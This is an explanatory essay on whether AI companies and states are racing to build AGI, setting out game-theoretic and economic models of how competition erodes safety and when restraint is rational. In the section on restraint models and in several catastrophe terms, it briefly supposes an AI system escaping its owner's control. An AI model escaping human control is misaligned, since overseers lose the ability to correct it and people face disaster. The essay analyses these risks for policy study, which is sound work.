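# AI development races: whether they occur, and who, if anyone, should win

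## What counts as an AI race, and what winning would mean

An AI development race is a contest in which companies or states try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals. Many politicians and executives describe current AI development this way, usually as a race between the United States and China, and say their own side has to win.

President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States leads China in AI and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman has said since 2024 that either the United States and its allies will build the technology and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments will use it to secure and extend their own power, according to Stan's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026). In *The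 AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue instead that AI competition has no finish line, that a lead brings small and temporary gains, and that racing for one could end in catastrophe.

Some of this quarrel is about facts. A good part of it, though, is about what people mean by "race" and "win".

### Races, competition and arms build-ups

A race in the strict sense has at least two actors that speed up development mainly to reach a goal before each other. The motive is the hardest part to establish from outside, since a company that spends heavily because customers are paying looks much like one that spends heavily because it fears a rival. Racing, however, describes one actor's conduct. It means choosing speed over safety or other aims because a rival might get there first, so one government can race against another that is not racing.

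Ordinary competition has no end point. Companies keep competing for customers, and the one in second place still earns money. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because although countries like to outgrow each other, no level of output ends the contest. An arms build-up is closer to a race, since each side takes the other's actions into account, but it too can go on indefinitely. Arbel and Tokson put military AI in this category, as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 compared AI competition to the space race, which it said America had won. Arbel and Tokson accept that the space race had an end point, planting a flag on the Moon, but deny that AI has one.

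Whether a race has a finish line affects how much a delay matters. If the winner takes everything, losing by three months is as bad as losing by ten years. In a market or an arms build-up, a competitor that is three months late loses roughly three months of sales or relative strength, and can make up the loss later.

### Four contests under one name

American AI companies compete with one another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans across all cognitive domains. In *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes a race among these developers to get there first. He says it is driving spending on American data centres and computing infrastructure, which estimates put at a trillion dollars or more in 2027. Huxiu's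 *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information, which cited two people with knowledge of a staff meeting, that Altman told employees OpenAI could not let itself fall behind competitors such as Anthropic while it waited for others to agree on limits. This account is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's own *Built for broad benefit*, which describes the incentives of commercial and national competition as hard to escape.

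The contest between the United States and China involves different actors and possibly different goals. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum calls it an "AI arms race" that the United States must not lose. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, object that Washington has reduced the contest to a sprint for AGI. They count at least five races with China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy and to shape the global market for AI technology. A country could lead in one of these while trailing in another.

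Military AI is a separate contest because an army benefits from a model only after building it into weapons, planning and intelligence work. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest and most effectively wins, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated the logic of racing more openly than most officials. In remarks that Arbel and Tokson quote, he said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, where alignment is the degree to which AI systems act as their designers and users intend.

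Finally, countries compete to put AI to use across the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts the American drive towards AGI with Chinese efforts to make models efficient, get them adopted and build them into physical products. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast with Chan that American labs are "chasing the prize" while the Chinese government and its labs pursue applications.

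People who talk about the AI race often switch between these contests without saying so. For example, OpenAI has argued against rules on copyrighted training material, a commercial matter, by saying they would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

### Where the finish line might be

By Chan's account, American companies are racing to build AGI. A race to AGI between the United States and China is much more doubtful. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want AI as a tool for other ends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concluded in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. They cited low government investment in frontier systems, the movement of researchers between leading labs and countries, and the number of advanced models that anyone could download. This evidence is mostly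 about a race between states, so companies that pay for their own computing could still be racing.

AGI is also a poor finish line because nobody can be sure when someone has crossed it. Edelman said that no memo will announce AGI's arrival, and that one could argue a form of it already exists. If that is right, someone has already won by this measure, and the race has continued.

Superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains, is a more demanding goal but no more precisely defined. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to prove that they have enough safeguards before passing each limit, but they did not say where the first should lie, as Constantin (2026) observed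 in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. On this view, superintelligence comes in degrees, and the developer that reaches one level first may not be first to the next.

A decisive strategic advantage is a technological and military lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that this is the one goal that clearly makes AI development a race, because the contest ends once somebody achieves it. Without such an advantage, the losers can catch up or at least resist the leader together. AGI and superintelligence are defined by what a system can do, whereas a decisive strategic advantage depends on the lead over rivals, so the same system might give it to a developer ten years ahead but not to one three months ahead. Altman reportedly described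 a version for companies at the staff meeting, in which one firm gets so far ahead that it can stop all the others from continuing. He opposed that outcome and preferred an international regulator.

Arbel and Tokson argue that using such a lead to win a lasting military victory would mean conquering the rival, destroying its capacity for AI research and policing it permanently, or threatening it with annihilation until it submitted. If that is the aim, they argue, the public should be told. Their list assumes that the rival would keep trying, and a proponent could reply that a large enough lead would make the rival settle without a threat.

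The history of the atomic bomb supports both views. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, notes that being first mattered enormously during the Second World War, when a German, Japanese or Soviet bomb would have changed the outcome. It is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made much difference in the Cold War. So the value of being first depends partly on the surrounding conflict, and people who disagree about the AI race may be disagreeing about how close the United States and China are to a struggle for survival.

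Winning could also mean holding the largest market share. The AI Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Market share is easy to measure, unlike AGI, but a company or country that leads this year may lose its lead the next, so by this standard nearly everyone is in an ongoing competition rather than a race.

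### The argument for racing to AGI

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the most careful statement of "AGI Racing", their name for the view that some actor, most often the US government, should race to AGI. They oppose this view. They define an actor as racing to AGI if it acts on frontier AI mainly to speed up its own development and so get AGI before others. Unless other reasons override these priorities, such an actor should avoid rules or voluntary limits that slow its own developers, and should slow its competitors down.

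They find four assumptions behind the view.

- AGI is technically feasible soon. If it were a century away, few people would feel much urgency.
- Controlling AGI while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage. AGI could automate most labour, and large numbers of AGI systems working together could speed up science and industry. Economic and technological superiority would then turn into military superiority.
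- A nation's security and prosperity depend heavily on who holds that advantage. The usual fear is of an authoritarian state that makes its domination permanent, but any opposing state in that position would be a grave threat.
- Some other actor is racing to AGI already, or probably will.

The argument needs all four assumptions. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 but thinks rivals would match it within months has no reason to treat its arrival as decisive. Whether being first would give lasting power is in serious doubt. Someone who accepts every assumption except the last has reason to watch rivals closely, and perhaps to prepare, but no urgent reason to race.

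Many proponents of racing grant that AGI might escape human control, but argue that researchers need more capable systems to learn how to align them, and that such systems can later do some of the research. If so, slowing down improves safety less than it seems to, because it also slows safety research.

The argument as stated is about national self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that anyone who says a country morally ought to race must also claim that its victory would be much better for the world, at least if morality counts everyone's interests. One might argue, for instance, that liberal democracies (states with competitive elections, legal limits on the executive and protected individual rights) are much less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. Trump's remark about whoever wins appeals to self-interest. The head of OpenAI made the moral claim, or something near it,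 when he told the Senate that an American-led AI built on democratic values must prevail over an authoritarian one.

If the four assumptions give Washington a self-interested reason to race, they give Beijing the same reason. The moral claim, by contrast, supports only one side, and someone from neither country, such as a Brazilian or a Kenyan, could accept it.

### Two games

Game theory makes the role of the rival's choice explicit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the pro-racing view as a game between two actors, A and B, who each either hold back or race. Each cell of the payoff table lists A's payoff first.

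| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, the only set of choices from which neither actor gains by changing its choice alone.

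In another version of the game, only the payoff for racing against a restrained rival changes, from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because a hurried project might go wrong even when the rival isn't racing.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A should still race. But if B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, since restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.5. The game has become a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, with two equilibria in which either both hold back or both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back only if *p* is above 0.8. Two actors who both want restraint can therefore end up racing because neither is more than 80% sure the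 other will hold back, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each would race however sure it was.

Other payoffs in the same order would move the four-fifths threshold, so it should not be taken as an estimate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the ordering of their payoffs matters. After arguing that racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than its proponents think, they lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 and for racing alone to 3. This changes the ordering and puts the payoffs on the border between the two games, because racing now only ties with restraint when the rival holds back but still beats it when the rival races.

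### The security dilemma

Each side's actions also change the other's expectations. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and prompt it to respond. If Washington builds data centres and loosens safety rules because it fears that China might race, officials in Beijing may read this as a bid for dominance and speed up. Washington then has the evidence of a Chinese race that it lacked at the start. In the trust dilemma, this means each side's precautions have lowered the other's *p* below the threshold.

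Arbel and Tokson think that talk of an AI race can set this off by itself, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn of a self-fulfilling prophecy. Both pairs describe a mechanism but don't document a case in which American rhetoric changed a Chinese decision. Still, if they are right, a government's own conduct helps determine whether the fourth assumption behind racing is true.

The claim that a particular side must win the AI race assumes answers to three separate questions. Are companies or governments racing, and towards what? Would it be better for the world if one of them came first rather than another? If so, would that justify racing? A person may doubt that China is racing and still prefer an American victory if there were a race, or may firmly prefer an American victory but think that racing to achieve it is too dangerous.

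## Models in which competition leads developers to race

The payoff tables above assume the rewards of racing. To work out when a developer gains by racing, a model has to derive those rewards from factors such as the size of the prize, the distance between the rivals and the danger that comes with speed.

Economists have modeled races for patents since the 1970s. In a patent race, several firms spend money on research, the first to make the invention gets the patent, and the others get little in return for their spending. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the theory from early models, such as Glenn Loury's 1979 model, in which each firm makes a single investment choice, to later ones, such as Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1987 model, in which firms watch each other's progress and respond. In these later models, a firm may overtake the leader, or fall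 behind and reduce its effort.

A firm that loses a patent race loses only the money it spent. An AI race could also cause a disaster that harms the losers as well as the winner, so every firm has a reason to be careful, even one with no chance of winning. But a firm that hurries gets the whole benefit of being early and bears only part of the danger it creates.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a very simple model of such a race, which later authors have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.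 The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because those teams never switch on an AI.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

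Enmity, *e*, is the advantage of coming first rather than second when no catastrophe occurs, as a fraction of the difference between winning safely and suffering a disaster. That advantage can come from anything, including profit, and doesn't require hatred. Suppose a company would gain 10 by winning, get nothing if a rival won and lose 20 in a disaster. Coming first rather than second is worth 10 to it, and winning safely rather than suffering a disaster is worth 30, so *e* is a third. If it would lose 200 in a disaster instead, *e* is about 0.05.

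### A leader with a rival close behind

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader has capability *c* and the second team has *c* − *D*, so *D* is the size of the lead. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its score is *c* − *s*, and the second team can beat it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. The second team's AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. So it leaves the leader alone as long as

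(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity *e* | Highest safety the leader can afford | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

At *e* = 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would lose, because the second team could win with safety just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If the leader drops to 0.4, the second team gets about 0.2 either way and has no reason to overtake. At *e* = 1, the second team would abandon every precaution rather than lose, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without falling behind. The teams in these examples cut safety even though none of them wants a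 disaster or misjudges the risk.

The formula gives some support to people who want their own side to build a long lead and use it for safety, since doubling the lead doubles the precaution it allows. However, teams in this model get their capabilities by chance rather than by racing, so the model can't show whether the safety gained from a lead would outweigh the risks taken to get it. Halving *e* would also do as much good as doubling *D*.

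### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. A company may be in the second position if it knows how many researchers it has but not how hard the problem is.

Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same safety level, and each of *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams makes the expected loss smaller, because a team that will probably lose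 has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI. When capabilities are public, adding teams raises the risk because the top two are more likely to be close in capability.

The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when *e* = 1 and capabilities lie between 0 and 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
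| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Two teams run no risk if neither knows where it stands, but a 42% risk once they know. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have much hope of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to take them to stay in front.

Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and μ = 6, increasing the number of teams from two to five cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak. When enmity and μ are both low, making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private.

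Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) made the outcome depend partly on chance. They modelled two states developing a dangerous military technology, where the parameter *m* sets how decisive a lead in performance is. A state that is 0.2 ahead after accounting for its precautions wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches *D*/*e*, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

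More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in caution then greatly improves the chance of winning. Publishing capabilities can raise or lower the danger, since states cut corners when they learn they are close together and take more care when they learn they are far apart. In one example, with enmity at 0.9, public information is the more dangerous condition only when the decisiveness parameter *m* is above 6. The warning about public information therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead nearly settles the outcome. If leads matter less than that, the warning would be a poor reason for AI companies to keep their progress secret.

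Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its arsenal quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Each of their historical cases represents one combination of gap size (small or large) and information (public or private), so the cases show what the mechanism might look like but don't test it.

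Another version of the model drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser runs dangerous tests too, each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit, so both are less cautious. With enmity at 0.9, states that don't know their capabilities choose a safety level 45% lower when both contribute equally to the risk than when only the winner does, provided they weren't already at complete safety. This version is probably closer to AI development, since several AI companies train powerful models at the same time.

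*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that can announce a hazard it finds in its own system. In the model, hazards are more likely when research is well advanced, so the announcement also suggests that the laboratory is further along than its competitor thought. The competitor learns that rushing is more dangerous, but also that it may be behind, which gives it a reason to rush.

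### Three labs in a race with dates

These models can rank races by danger but can't show how many months faster a race would go. The economist Gan (2026) added dates and percentages to one such model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Gan's model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do, and better models speed up the research. Using a capable model adds some risk of catastrophe every month, and training each more capable one adds further risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. If labs go slower, they know more about safety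 when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer exposed to the risks at that level. With the numbers Gan chose, the extra knowledge lowers risk more than the longer exposure raises it.

In this model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all of them stand to gain. Without a catastrophe, each lab keeps its business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other wins it 55% of the time.

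For the industry as a whole, one more month of delay is worth accepting if it removes a risk of at least 0.25%, measured in cumulative hazard, which is close to a probability when it is small. This threshold is just the cost of receiving profits a month later. One of the labs will win the prize in any case, so the prize gives the industry as a whole no reason to hurry.

A lab deciding alone wants 8.3%. Of this, 0.25% reflects the same loss from waiting. Another 0.5% comes from a hazard externality, because the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and the other two labs bear the rest. The remaining 7.5% comes from the contest, since a month's delay improves the rivals' odds of taking the prize.

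| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule in the third row nearly stops capability research, and the labs finish in under six years only because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in that time. Under a rule that allowed at most a year's delay, the probability of a catastrophe would still be close to 50%.

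In Gan's model, making labs spend more on safety helps less than limiting their speed. If every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe in a race would fall only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs would also put more into capability research. The same safety spending under a common rule would reduce it to 4.1%. The White House Accord of September 2026 covers safety controls but not speed, so it would not slow the race in the model.

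Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between the 75% and 5.8% risks. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, which removes the hazard externality, the risk falls to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, so the prize has three times as much effect on a lab that counts only a third of the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. If the race carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, this average would be 44%, and the hazard externality would account for the larger share.

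### More labs, open publication and one lab's restraint

In Gan's model, more competitors make each lab race harder. Two labs each put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the maximum the model allows. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. This calculation divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, labs may respond to extra competitors by racing less hard, but total risk still rises in every case Gan worked out, from one lab to five.

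*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that new firms bring in extra money or chips. Gan's model gives every new lab its own computing power, whereas this one divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety, and when there are more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

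In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, without anyone imposing it, if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would then work from one shared frontier. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up all the others, so each would take into account all the danger it added.

This seems to contradict the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which two evenly matched teams that know each other's capabilities drop all precautions. Those teams know how capable their rivals are but can still overtake them by skipping precautions, whereas Gan's labs share the research itself, so hurrying gives nobody an advantage. Real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too, so a policy of partial openness could resemble Armstrong's case more than Gan's.

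If one lab slows to the common-rule pace alone, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. According to an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, they find that a firm that convincingly promises to move slowly should lead its competitors to slow down as well. In both results, rivals slow down when one firm does, at least for large cuts, but going by Gan's numbers, a pledge by one company would leave most of the danger in place.

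### Racing for a prize of negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the market is below a critical size, and that above this size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

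In a hypothetical example, winning is worth 10 to a firm, a rival's success is worth 0, and doom is worth −20. If the firm stays out, others will build AGI anyway with a 40% chance of doom, so its expected payoff is −8. If it joins, the chance of doom stays the same, but it has an even chance of winning if doom is avoided, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −5. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which is worth 0 to it, but it joins because others will build AGI anyway.

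The 40% chance of losing 20 appears in both sums, so it doesn't affect the choice, and neither would a 40% chance of losing 200. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a general version of this result, in which the catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. On that view, warnings about how bad the disaster would be can't slow anyone down.

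But the cancellation depends on the firm having no effect on the danger. Suppose joining raises the chance of doom from 40% to 50%. If doom has a payoff of −20, the firm expects −7.5 from joining and −8 from staying out, so it still joins. If doom has a payoff of −200, it expects −97.5 from joining and −80 from staying out, so it stays out. The size of the catastrophe also matters in Armstrong's model, where a worse disaster means a lower *e*. An executive who says that AGI will come with or without the company is therefore making a factual claim that much of the case for joining the race rests on, and the claim is more believable when many other companies are already in the field.

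Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may reduce the risk, because developers can spend more on safety as well as capability. A cap on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many firms but increase it when there are few.

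### Where the incentives come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the number of companies, three, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures are judgments, so the 18 months is not a measurement of how fast labs race. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the labs in the model chose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win must be if labs race that hard. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates.

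Some of the assumptions affect the explanation as well as the figures. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 5 to 10%. If racing carried a risk that low, impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to push labs past the assumed speed, even without a prize to compete for. Gan replies that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an estimate that also covers futures without one. This is reasonable, but nobody knows how much higher.

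Competition does not always make developers rush. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms deploy too early when moving first gives them an advantage. When firms can instead learn from a rival's experience, each may wait and let the other take the risk. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and find conditions under which mutual restraint lasts.

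The models are good evidence that if first place is worth much more than second, the rivals are close and each bears only part of the danger it creates, sensible developers who fear a catastrophe may still race towards it. They cannot establish that OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese government is in that position. To know that, researchers would have to find out what these actors expect to gain by coming first, how close they think their rivals are and whether they believe their own restraint would make any difference. A company that expects customers to switch to the better product whenever it arrives has little to lose by coming second. If its *e* is 0.2 and it has a lead of 0.2, it can take every precaution and still win, according to the same formula that predicts disaster in other cases.

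## Models in which restraint is rational

A government that fears disaster more than it fears losing may prefer not to race, as long as its rival doesn't race either. Several models show how much worse than losing a disaster has to be for restraint to be rational.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence already has reason to prefer mutual restraint. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival that saw such a project nearing completion would fear losing its nuclear deterrent. It might attack the data centres first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. A system able to overcome a superpower's armed forces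 would also threaten its owner's survival if the owner lost control of it. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, so a democratic country that won the race might cease to be democratic.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its restrained rival with 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. In the first section's trust dilemma, the states had less to gain from mutual restraint, and the threshold was 80%. The low threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be good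 enough even if it were far from perfect.

Restraint is not automatic in these models. In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, so it builds. If it put the chance of China building one at 5%, it would hold back.

The argument is incomplete because the three dangers show only that racing is harmful, while a trust dilemma also requires each state to prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Someone who thinks war is unlikely and control is feasible could accept both assumptions and still want to win.

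### When acceleration stops paying

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) state the missing condition exactly. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If one accelerates alone, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, where *c* covers harm from loss of control, misuse and war.

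A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

If *A* is 100, *B* is 40 and *x* is 0.3, accelerating alone is worth 0.2 × 60, or 12, before subtracting the cost.

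| A country's expected payoff | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 72 | 62 |
| Its rival accelerates alone | 48 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 60 | 50 |

At a cost of 10, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. At a cost of 20, it prefers to keep to the baseline pace if its rival does. But mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium at every cost, even 1,000, because a country whose rival accelerates incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too. Firms in the previous section raced for a prize of negative value for the same reason.

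Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose both keep the baseline pace until one breaks away, after which both accelerate for good. With a cost of 10, and leaving aside any earnings before AGI, a country that breaks away gets 72 if AGI arrives in that round and 60 if it arrives later. It gets 70 if both keep the baseline pace. Breaking away is therefore better only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival can respond is above five in six. So even countries in a prisoner's dilemma can hold back if each can see fairly quickly what the other is doing, and if AGI isn't imminent.

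### How bad a disaster has to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines how bad uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for self-interested states to stop racing to build it. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause, and four quantities determine their choices.

- The capability gap is the front-runner's lead, which is zero for equal rivals.
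- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes all. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence is *C*. A disaster gives both states −*C*, whichever of them caused it.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, limits how much a difference in speed matters. When σ is low, a small difference nearly settles the contest.

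In this model, a state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and a state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so a racing state's victory brings a 15% chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers. If both states pause, one of them still wins safely in the end, so a pause here is closer to very careful development than to a permanent ban.

Take equal rivals with *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. Racing against a paused rival gives a boost of (1 − 0.85)/0.1, or 1.5, and the racer wins with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−1.5), where *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718. That is about 0.818, so racing alone raises its chance from 50% to about 82%. It gets nothing if the other state wins, so its expected payoff is

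0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

Pausing is worth 0.5, and racing alone is worth the same when *C* is about 1.59. Racing alone therefore stops being worthwhile once the drop from losing to disaster is about 1.6 times the drop from winning to losing. This corresponds to an enmity of about 0.39 in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

A state whose rival is racing needs a much stronger reason to pause. If it pauses, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing is better only if *C* is above about 8.9.

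| *C* | Both pause | Race against a paused rival | Both race | Pause against a racing rival | Confidence in the rival needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | None is enough |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.31 | 31% |
| 6 | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.48 | −0.55 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | None is needed |

Below 1.59, the states are in what Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, where both race although each would get more if both paused. Between 1.59 and 8.9, they are in Trust, which has one equilibrium where both pause and another where both race. Above 8.9, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. The last column gives figures for Katzke and Futerman's point that states need less assurance as racing becomes more dangerous.

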